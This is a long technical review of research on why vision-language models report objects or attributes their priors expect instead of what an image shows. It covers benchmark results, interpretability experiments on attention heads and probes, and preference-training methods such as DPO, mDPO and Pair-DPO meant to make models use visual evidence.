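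If so, a model's blank answer can change with the prompt. ViSiP-Bench's prompt includes an invitation to guess if the model can't see the image. Using the same prompt with and without the picture keeps the wording constant, but the invitation applies only when the picture is missing. The blank answer may then differ from the answer the model's prior would favor with a picture present. Collecting blank answers with and without the invitation would show how much the adherence rates depend on the invitation.

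*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why models invent pictures. If the questions in the training data already reveal most of what the images would add, a model that ignores the images can come close to the lowest possible training loss. More data of the same kind will not distinguish it from a model that uses them. The paper also notes that the training data never include examples with the image missing, so the model does not learn what to do without one. The first part of this argument depends on how redundant the images are, which likely varies between datasets.

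The paper adds that pictures enter training collections because they are noteworthy. This would fit a result from Asadi and colleagues, who asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings. A model's prior about pictures can differ from what is typical in the world, which is one more reason to measure it instead of assuming it.

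### Whether larger models resist the prior better

Ma and colleagues conclude that prior adherence does not improve with scale. Their results for open-weight models point the other way:

| Model family (billions of parameters) | Prior adherence, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (2, 8, 14, 38) | 51.5%, 47.2%, 38.6%, 30.0% |
| InternVL3 (2, 14, 38, 78) | 62.8%, 48.4%, 36.8%, 37.0% |
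| Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7, 32, 72) | 63.2%, 55.4%, 42.8%, 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (2, 4, 8) | 59.4%, 51.1%, 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (2, 9, 27) | 55.6%, 51.2%, 39.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5, 7, 72) | 72.1%, 67.1%, 59.5% |

Adherence fell at 14 of the 15 steps up in model size and rose by 0.15 points at the other. Accuracy rose at all 15. The paper says larger models sometimes adhere more strongly within a category, but its breakdown shows adherence falling in all six categories at every step.

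The exact rates are less certain than the direction. For the largest models, the category rates average well below the overall rate. GPT-5.5's category rates average 19%, compared with 26% overall. Unequal category sizes would not explain this gap, because the two sets of figures agree closely for some small models.

The results indicate that increasing model size has not eliminated the problem. The paper also reports that as models get larger, the picture greatly changes their confidence on more questions, but the number of questions on which it has little effect does not fall. Newer models are not always better either. Qwen3.5-9B repeated its blank answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the older and slightly smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

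Other benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether larger models do better. On CDH-Bench, the standard Qwen3-VL models' accuracy on altered images, averaged over both question formats, rose from 36.2% at 2 billion parameters to 50.8% at 32 billion. But Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones on VLMBias and gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often. A larger model may both process images more accurately and have stronger priors about the usual facts, in which case the net effect of size could depend on the test.

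### Whether reasoning helps

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In VLMBias, accuracy rose with the length of this reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. This is a correlation, and accuracy may have fallen because models reason longest about the hardest pictures. The share of expected answers kept falling as the reasoning grew longer, so a growing share of the errors were of other kinds. The model o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. Telling models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference.

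When Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason step by step, its prior adherence rose from 42.67% to 47.71% and its accuracy fell from 51.29% to 43.11%. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, about 5 went to answers that followed the prior and 3 to other wrong options, so reasoning strengthened the prior but also caused unrelated mistakes.

CDH-Bench gives the opposite result for a model of the same family and size. Chen and colleagues compared the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a Thinking version, which is trained to reason before answering. The Thinking version scored 51.5% on altered images and the Instruct version 43.5%. At 2 billion parameters, the Thinking version led by 17 points. Neither result settles whether reasoning in general strengthens the prior, because prompting a model to reason is different from training it to, and the benchmarks also differ.

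### Facts about one object and expectations about a scene

Most of these results concern what a single object is usually like. Two thirds of CDH-Bench's pairs are about an object's count or attributes, and most VLMBias questions are about the parts of familiar things. CDH-Bench's relational pairs come closer to testing scene co-occurrence, since some put an object in the wrong setting, such as a whale in a fish tank. On the 100 relational pairs, the drop in multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 34 for GPT-5.4 mini. ViSiP-Bench also includes unusual settings, such as a police officer teaching a class, but it groups its questions by type of general knowledge, not by which objects appear together.

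VLMBias shows that surroundings can trigger an expectation about an object. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of that fall became correct answers. Other errors rose from 7% to 27%, so the models often still couldn't count when the background no longer suggested an answer. The researchers also cropped the animal pictures, which may have made the legs easier to see. In other tasks, the "background" was the rest of a flag or game board rather than a scene such as a kitchen.

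The test in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the missing-sink case. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, includes 160 pairs of original and altered pictures in which the altered one lacks an expected part of an object. Eight models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the originals and 52.8% on the altered pictures. For 43.3% of the questions about the altered pictures, they gave the answer that would be right for the usual object. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 57.7%. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before the question, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

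Sun and colleagues also showed the models both pictures together and asked them to compare the two. This helped in the benchmark's other four categories, but average accuracy on missing parts fell to 35.4%. They suggest that the original picture may make the normal object more salient. Comparing two pictures is also harder than answering a question about one, which may explain part of the drop.

Missing parts also differ from missing objects. A bicycle almost always has handlebars, while a kitchen is likely but not certain to have a sink, and a model may learn these two expectations in different ways. BEAF and Causal-HalBench do test whole objects in scenes, but their results above are for older models such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5.5's adherence rate of 26.0% on ViSiP-Bench therefore gives little indication of how often it would report a sink in a kitchen without one.

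## Finding out whether the model failed to see or overruled what it saw

The model may report a sink that isn't there in the edited kitchen for two broad reasons. The vision encoder or a later step may have lost the information about the bare worktop before it could affect the answer, in which case the evidence term in the log-odds formula is close to 0. Or the information may have arrived, but the prior outweighed it. The evidence term is then negative, as it should be, but smaller in magnitude than the prior term. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li et al.) calls the first a perception failure and the second a utilization failure.

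If the encoder discards the visual details of the worktop, preference training of the language model can't recover them and can only make the model less likely to report sinks. If those details reach the language model, training could in principle teach it to use them.

The wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed to see what was in the image or overruled it, so most of the studies below examine the inside of the model. The converted image patches, called image tokens, pass with the text tokens through a stack of layers (26 to 80 in the models discussed here). Each layer updates the list of numbers at every position in the sequence, and the model predicts its next word from the numbers at the last position.

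### Redrawing the picture from the image tokens

Li and colleagues left the vision-language model unchanged and trained an image generator to redraw a picture using only the numbers at the image tokens' positions after the model's final layer. The generator learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its training should bias it toward drawing a horse with four legs. If it draws five, the information about the fifth leg must have come from the image tokens.

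They tested this on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues' benchmark with three small models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B), which had all answered almost none of the leg-counting questions correctly. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. Their counts matched the altered animal in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% for the other two. In smaller tests with 50 pictures each, people could also identify the altered colour, size or weight in 92% to 98% of the redrawn pictures.

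The encoder and the language model had therefore both preserved the information about the extra leg. Each layer of the language model computes its image tokens from the previous layer's, so anything the generator could recover at the end must have been present in earlier layers, where the last position could still use it.

But a model can't always use the information that a researcher can decode from it. In this experiment, the generator drew the legs and people counted them. Nothing shows that the model had worked out a count of five anywhere. A photograph on a disk also contains every leg of the horse, but it doesn't contain a count of them. If the model can't turn the information it has into a number, there was no correct count for the prior to overrule. This seems to happen fairly often, since removing the backgrounds in Vo and colleagues' experiments turned many of the expected answers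 into miscounts.

### Comparing the cases that went right with those that went wrong

A more telling test checks whether the information is any weaker when the model gets the answer wrong. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They showed the models 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. Depending on the model, the answer was the object's usual colour instead of the one shown for 4% to 42% of the pictures.

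The researchers trained linear probes, classifiers that can only take a weighted sum of their inputs, to read the colour from each model's internal numbers. A linear probe has far less power to construct an answer than an image generator does. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between the pictures a model got right and those it got wrong.

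Weak encoding therefore doesn't explain which colour questions the model gets wrong. This is better evidence that the model overruled what it saw than the redrawn animals provide, although even a linear probe may read the colour from a feature the model never uses.

In the same paper, the success rate across seven models correlated at 0.85 with how far the shown colour's score exceeded the usual colour's score in the final layer. This correlation is less informative than it looks. The researchers counted an answer as a success when the shown colour had the higher final score, so the two quantities are bound to be closely related.

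### Asking about one step at a time

One can also look for the point of failure by asking the model ordinary questions. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* used a fill-in-the-blank task with sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. From the text alone, a model tends to answer "volleyball".

The researchers divided the task into four stages. In the first, they asked whether anyone in the picture was playing soccer. In the second, they asked whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. In the third, they swapped the two sports, so the right answer was "no". The fourth was the original task. They then took sentences that a model had completed wrongly without the picture, and compared those it got right with the picture to those it still got wrong.

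| Model | Stage 1, error remained / corrected | Stage 2, error remained / corrected | Stage 3, error remained / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

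The average gap was 9.8 percentage points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third. The researchers conclude that rejecting the misleading alternative is a critical step. On this account, the models detect the soccer and link it to the women, but can't rule out volleyball.

The comparison between stages is unreliable because "no" is the correct answer only in the third. A model that says "yes" too readily will score well on the first two stages without looking carefully, and badly on the third. Gemma's scores suggest that it often agreed both that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball.

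High scores also leave little room for a difference between the corrected cases and those where the error remained, but converting the percentages to odds corrects for this. On average, the odds of a right answer were 3.3 times higher in the corrected cases at the first stage, 3.5 times higher at the second and 4.4 times higher at the third. The difference is thus only slightly larger at the third stage, and the cases where the error remained already did worse at the first, which tests plain recognition. The third stage also comes close to repeating the original task, since a model that fills the blank with "volleyball" will naturally agree that the women are playing volleyball.

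### Testing the encoder alone, and the model without its picture

Ren, Yu and colleagues (*NoLan*, 2026) tested the two halves of LLaVA-1.5 separately to find the source of its errors. They took the POPE questions about random objects that the model had answered wrongly and had its CLIP encoder judge from the same pictures whether each object was present. CLIP was right 83.0% of the time, and they conclude that the errors come mainly from the language model.

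Their other figures undermine this conclusion. Precision, the share of CLIP's "present" judgements that were right, was 83.7%. Recall, the share of present objects that it detected, was 98.3%. If *p* is the share of questions where the object was present, these two figures imply

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1-0.208\,p$$

which matches the published accuracy when *p* is about 0.82. Most of LLaVA's errors in this test were therefore objects that it had missed. A system that always answered "present" would have scored 82%, almost as well as CLIP. When the object really was absent, CLIP wrongly judged it present about 85% of the time. For false objects, the experiment gives more reason to suspect the encoder than to clear it.

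In a second test, Ren and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities with and without the picture. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It averaged 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture changed the output less when the model was wrong. This is consistent with the prior having dominated, but also with the model being unable to make out the object, since a picture that conveys little will change the output little.

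Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, made the same comparison layer by layer. They measured how much the hidden state at the last token position differed with and without the picture, separating questions where the picture changed the model's answer from questions where it did not. The differences were similar for both groups in the early layers, then diverged at around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, and at around layers 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers found a similar point of divergence in all ten models they tested, on six datasets.

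Some separation was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted the questions by whether the answers with and without the picture differed, and two runs that end in different answers must differ by the final layer. The more informative result is how late the separation starts. On a test with pictures that contradict common knowledge, the size of the difference in Qwen's later layers correlated at 0.72 with a correct answer, compared with 0.15 for the earlier layers. This was also partly expected, because a correct answer on such a test usually has to differ from the answer without the picture. The method shows where the picture begins to affect the answer, but not why it sometimes has too little effect.

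### When the picture overrides what the model knows

In all the experiments so far, the questions were about the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (*Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, 2026) used recoloured objects from the collection that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used, but asked two questions about each object, such as "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red".

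The five models were at least 86% accurate on the first question. On the second, they were 92% to 96% accurate when the picture showed a normal strawberry, but only 18% to 56% when it showed a blue one. They usually gave the colour in the picture, although the question was about strawberries in general and they had evidently learned the answer.

Li and colleagues also found the reverse of prior override, where the image overrides what the model has learned. They showed the model a watermelon with a red rind and told it to ignore the image and give the rind's usual colour, but it still answered "red". The visual information can't simply have been too weak, because it determined the answer despite a direct instruction to ignore it.

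Li and colleagues also measured both failures on a larger set of pictures covering colour, size, count, weight, and place or time. They asked each question once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer shown in the picture and the usual answer. Averaged over six models, the picture's answer was more probable 45.7% of the time under the first instruction, and the usual answer was more probable 68.9% of the time under the second. The models favoured the correct answer under both instructions for the same picture in only 14.7% of cases.

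These three figures imply that the model preferred the usual answer under both instructions in about 54% of cases, and the picture's answer under both in about 31%. So the instruction did not change the preferred answer in about 85% of cases. On each question, the models tended to favor either what they saw or what they knew, whatever the instruction, but they had no general preference for one over the other.

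### Swapping and disabling parts of the model

Lietzow and colleagues intervened in a model's calculations in two ways to find out how it arrives at the usual colour. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, saves one component's output from the first run and inserts it into the second. If the second run now gives the first run's answer, that component carried information that determines the answer. In ablation, the researcher disables the component, here by setting its output to zero, to see whether the model needs it.

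The components of most interest were attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the sequence to others. A model has hundreds of them. The researchers kept the picture the same and swapped head outputs between the run that asked about "this strawberry" and the run that asked about strawberries "usually". They scored each swap as

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}}-m_{\text{target}}}$$

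where *m* is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour shown. The source is the run that supplies the output, and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose *m* is +4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "this" run. If inserting one head's output from the "this" run lowers +4 to −1, the restoration is (−1 − 4)/(−6 − 4), or 0.5. That head alone accounts for half of the difference between the two runs.

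Most heads scored close to 0. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's heads stood out, including some that worked against the inserted answer. The heads that promoted it made up 1.6% to 3.8%, or 8 to 24 heads per model.

When Lietzow and colleagues disabled all the promoting heads together, 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture. Only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct answers about the colour in the picture changed to the usual colour. They conclude that these models report what the image shows by default and need a small set of heads to answer from knowledge instead.

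The effect of a single head varies between models. In PaliGemma 3B, disabling one head changed 59% of the answers about the usual colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no single head changed most of the answers that the whole group changed. A few late-layer heads added the colour itself to the model's calculations. Most of the others seemed to control which information the model used, and in two of the three model families they did so by shifting attention between the picture and the text.

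The researchers repeated the procedure on pictures with oddities other than colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads as in the colour tests. Disabling the heads identified with the new pictures changed 38% to 59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of the image-based ones, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

The role of these heads is uncertain. The two runs differed only in the question, so the heads may respond to the word "usually" instead of settling a conflict between sight and knowledge. When the researchers kept the question fixed and varied the picture, they selected partly different heads. Disabling those heads changed up to 41% of the image-based answers and, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, almost none of the knowledge-based ones. So answers based on the picture can also depend on particular heads.

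The second reason matters more for the false sink. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only the pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467. Whenever the model gave the usual colour, then, it was correctly answering a question about the usual colour. The experiment does not show that the same heads are responsible when a model is asked about the banana in a picture and wrongly answers "yellow".

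False claims in the prompt seem to act through different parts of the network than learned expectations do. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* disabled three to ten attention heads in each of three models that had been accepting false object counts from the prompt. The share of answers repeating the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and correct counts rose to over 70%. Many of these heads were in the first layers, whereas those in Lietzow and colleagues' study were mostly in the second half of the network. A treatment that stops a model from copying a false premise may therefore leave its learned expectations unchanged.

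Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching, but between pictures. They ran a model on a picture of a blue banana and replaced the activations at every position in one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. This changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the image tokens produced most of this effect, while replacing only those at the text tokens produced almost none.

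The result confirms that the answer depends on colour information stored in the image tokens. But it does not show how a prior overrides that information, because the swap replaces the evidence for blue with evidence for yellow. The researchers also report that no answer changed the other way, as expected, since they inserted only normal bananas.

Replacing only the last position changed at most 1% of their answers, although Lietzow and colleagues found large effects there. The difference is most likely due to the layer at which the swap was made. After a swap in a middle layer, later layers can still read "blue" from the untouched image tokens.

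### Why the studies point in different directions

The results conflict less once they are sorted by what the model had to report:

| Pictures | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recoloured objects, Lietzow and colleagues | Colour shown | 86% or more |
| Recoloured objects, Lietzow and colleagues | Usual colour | 18–56% |
| Recoloured objects, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Colour shown | 58–96% |
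| Animals with altered legs, Li and colleagues | Number of legs shown | Close to 0% |

Whether a model follows the picture depends heavily on the kind of fact. Li and colleagues found that models tended to follow the picture on colour and size, and to give the usual answer on count, weight, and place or time. A banana's colour fills every patch that the banana covers, so the evidence is strong and easy to read. To count legs, a model has to combine information from several patches, and to judge weight from a picture of a balance, it also has to reason about what the picture means. In the log-odds formula, the evidence term is probably large for colour and small for count, even when the image tokens contain everything needed for both.

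Noticing that a sink is missing seems closer to counting than to reading a colour, because the model has to infer this from the bare worktop.

It also matters whether the prompt presents the unusual fact in text or in a picture. When Li and colleagues put the fact in a sentence, the models followed it 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for a picture. They were equally good at ignoring either one. The comparison is unequal because a sentence states the fact outright, but the result suggests that models have trouble acting on pictures rather than setting aside a prior in general.

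Larger models were generally better at naming both the colour shown and an object's usual colour. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, InternVL2 gave the colour shown for 58% of pictures with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% with 7 billion to 96% with 72 billion, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%. In Lietzow and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the usual colour of recoloured objects rose from 18% for the 3-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL to 56% for the 7-billion version. Larger models therefore seem better at answering the question asked, rather than more reliant on either the picture or prior knowledge.

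Size doesn't fully explain the scores, because LLaVA-NeXT, which also has 7 billion parameters, scored only 22% on the same test. These methods also require access to a model's internals, so researchers have applied them to open models, most with 10 billion parameters or fewer. The leading commercial models may resolve conflicts between an image and learned priors differently.

### What is known about missing objects in full scenes

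Very little of this evidence concerns an object that is missing from an otherwise ordinary scene. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They patched five models on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask whether an object is in the picture. When the object is absent, it is often one that commonly occurs with the objects shown. The models wrongly answered "yes" in 13% to 16% of cases.

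The researchers first added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time to its normal output. Some components helped most when the model answered correctly, and others were more active when it named an absent object. Reducing the output of the second group cut false "yes" answers by 40% to 76%, but doing the same to randomly chosen components did not.

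Overall accuracy changed little, though it fell by up to 2 points in some models. On a yes/no test, a model that gives fewer false "yes" answers without becoming more accurate must be missing more of the objects that are there. For example, LLaVA's false "yes" answers fell from 5% to 3% with no change in accuracy. The intervention may therefore have worked partly by making the models say "no" more often.

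When the model wrongly answered "yes", restoring the components that normally support correct answers pushed it further towards the false one. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the prior has taken over the model's visual representations. A simpler reading is that restoring part of a normal run moves the answer towards that run's answer, which in these cases was wrong by definition. Still, the picture must have made the false answer more likely than noise did. That could happen if the stove and cabinets in the image tokens suggest a sink, or if something in the picture looks like one.

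The same intervention reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but meaningfully affected errors about attributes in only two. Findings about unusual attributes, such as a banana being blue, therefore may not apply to expected objects that are absent, such as a missing sink.

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations directly, using free descriptions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and found the patches it attended to most as it named each object that wasn't there. Then they masked those patches and had it describe the photograph again. If the object disappeared from the description, they concluded that the model had misread something in those patches, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that it called a bowl. If the model still named the object and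 its attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the error to the prior, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none.

Misreadings outnumbered errors from the prior by about two to one. If that is right, most false objects in ordinary photographs come from misreading the image, not from the prior overriding it, at least for this older model. But the mask may also hide a companion object that suggested the false one, so co-occurrence may have caused some of the apparent misreadings. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would show how often a false object disappears for unrelated reasons.

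In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) intervened on 32 heads of the same model, about 3% of the total. They selected heads whose attention to the image dropped around false objects, then kept those that affected the false words when disabled. Adjusting these heads lowered the share of captions with a false object from 37% to 23%, but it also lowered the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 78% to 70%. As with the existence questions, part of the improvement came from naming fewer objects.

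*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 124 full scenes with an expected object removed. Each scene also contains an unexpected object, and the benchmark uses a crop around it to test whether the model can recognize it up close. To test the prior, it adds increasingly confident misleading statements to the question, from "I suspect" to "I am certain". LLaVA-1.5's score for recognizing the cropped objects rose from 67.9 with 7 billion parameters to 78.3 with 13 billion, while its score for resisting the statements fell from 21.8 to 14.0. However, the resistance score measures deference to the user, which may have little to do with co-occurrence.

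The cropping test would be more useful if it also covered the removed objects. A researcher could show the model only the stretch of worktop where the sink used to be and ask whether there is a sink. If the model answers "no" to the crop but "yes" to the whole kitchen, it can tell that the worktop has no sink, and something about the rest of the room changes its answer. To check whether the model still represents the sink's absence when it sees the whole kitchen, the researcher would need a probe for that absence. The probe should be trained on unedited photographs so that it can't rely on traces of editing.

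## Choosing a preference-training method and knowing what it rewards

Preference training is the usual way to try to make a model use the visual information it has. But its standard form rewards the model for favouring the right response, whether or not the model used the picture to find it.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an image and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the edited kitchen, the prompt might be "Describe this image in detail." The chosen response could read "The kitchen has a stove and wooden cabinets, with a plain worktop below the window." The rejected response would replace "a plain worktop" with "a sink". A person, a stronger model or an object detector labels the responses.

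DPO (direct preference optimization) turns each pair into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid v,x)}\right)$$

Here *v* is the image, *x* the prompt, *y*⁺ the chosen response and *y*⁻ the rejected one.

- *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
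- *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio of the two shows how many times more probable the response has become.
- *β* controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. A common value is 0.1.
- *σ* is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response.

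Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the chosen response becomes twice as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.55. It falls by the same amount if the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one a fortieth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logs of the two ratios.

### How the loss can fall without the picture

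The two kitchen responses differ only in whether there is a sink, so the loss depends on how much training lowers the log-odds of claiming one. In the earlier example, stronger evidence, a weaker prior and a learned subtraction in detailed descriptions each lowered the log-odds by 3. Each would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, so DPO rewards removal and suppression equally on this pair.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, a study of models that read microscope slides of tissue, express the problem in algebra. They call the logarithm of each ratio a reward, *r*, and split it in two:

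$$r(y,v)=\bar r(y)+\delta(y,v)$$

The first part covers whatever the model has learned about a response without reading the details of the picture, such as how likely a sink is in any kitchen. The second part depends on those details. DPO compares two responses to one picture:

$$r(y^+,v)-r(y^-,v)=\big[\bar r(y^+)-\bar r(y^-)\big]+\big[\delta(y^+,v)-\delta(y^-,v)\big]$$

Training can increase the first bracket alone, by making "sink" less probable in every kitchen description.

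A controlled test suggests that something like this happens in practice. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision-language model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images deleted. They tested both models on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 0 to 6. The model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

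The training therefore didn't need images to produce its gain on this test. But DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little gain to lose by removing them. Two models can also reach similar averages in different ways, so the result doesn't prove that the model trained with images ignored them.

Wu, Wang and He (2026) report a similar result in *PEA-DPO*. They analysed models' internal representations and found that models often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with critical content removed. They attribute this failure to multimodal preference training.

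*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) covers a case where the picture was misleading. It used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs, each based on a factual question and a picture of a text passage that supported a false answer. Before training, when the model received evidence as both a picture and text, it strongly favoured whichever came second. DPO made it follow misleading pictures less often overall. The training slightly reduced the preference for pictures that came second but strengthened the preference for text that came second. The model seems to have learned to discount pictures in general rather than to judge when to trust them.

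### Comparing images instead of responses

Wang, Zhou and colleagues added two terms to the DPO loss and called the result mDPO. One term keeps the response the same and changes the image:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v^+,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v^+,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v^-,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v^-,x)}\right)$$

Here *v*⁺ is the original image and *v*⁻ is a randomly cropped copy. Both halves of the pair contain the same response, so the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the image cancels out. As a result, making a word less probable in every kitchen image no longer improves the training objective.

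The other term, an anchor, penalizes the model if the chosen response becomes less probable than it was before training. This discourages the model from reducing the loss by making both responses less probable.

The table compares mDPO with plain DPO on the same data. The last column comes from Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to 300 test cases.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with a false object |
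|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

The image comparison contributed more than the anchor. Removing it lowered Bunny's MMHalBench score from 2.96 to 2.36, while removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50. The choice of the worse image also mattered. When the researchers used an unrelated picture instead of a crop, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions contained a false object. They suggest that unrelated pictures are too easy to tell apart, so the model learns little about detail.

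About half of Bunny's gain over plain DPO on MMHalBench came from the 12 questions with a false premise, where its average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Accepting a false premise is a different error from assuming there is a sink because the image shows a stove, so the overall score is a weaker measure of co-occurrence errors than it seems.

Comparing images also lets the model take a shortcut. If the better image is always whole and the worse one always damaged, the model can reduce the loss by making detailed descriptions less probable whenever it detects damage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found signs of this with microscope slides. Their alternative, Pair-DPO, uses two real slides from different patients with the same type of cancer, one with a certain finding and one without. The loss falls as the model makes "present" more probable on the first slide than on the second, and "absent"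 more probable on the second than on the first. The equivalent for kitchens would be photographs of two similar kitchens, only one with a sink.

They measured how much the model's answer probabilities differed between the two slides, on a scale from 0 to 2. Training only on real pairs raised the average from 0.072 to 0.190. Training on mDPO-style pairs, in which the worse image had the relevant tissue removed, lowered it to 0.067. They suggest that the model learned to recognize the editing instead of the finding. Even 0.190 is small, but a perfect reader wouldn't score 2 either, because a slide doesn't always show what the patient's report describes.

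Pair-DPO also helped with ordinary photographs. On NaturalBench, which pairs images that call for different answers to the same question, it raised the main accuracy score of eight vision-language models by 6 to 14 points. Much of that gain may come from training on such pairs rather than from Pair-DPO itself, because accuracy per question was only 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

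Pair-DPO doesn't directly penalize the prior, because the shared part of the reward cancels. In the log-odds formula, it pushes the evidence terms for the two kitchens apart and can leave the prior at +3. The evidence term would then have to be strong enough to outweigh the prior, and the model could keep its general association between kitchens and sinks.

### Who writes the responses

Many preference datasets use corrections written by people or by a stronger model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO learns little from a correction that the model would almost never have written itself. The size of each update is proportional to

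$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,x)}\right)$$

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable. Suppose the correction starts with a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and the first updates make it 10<sup>13</sup> times more probable. If *β* is 0.1 and the rejected response hasn't changed, the factor drops to about 0.05. The model then learns very slowly from that pair, although the correction still has a probability of only 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. The paper concludes that DPO can never teach such a response. Strictly, that applies only if the starting probability is zero, which it never quite is in a language model.

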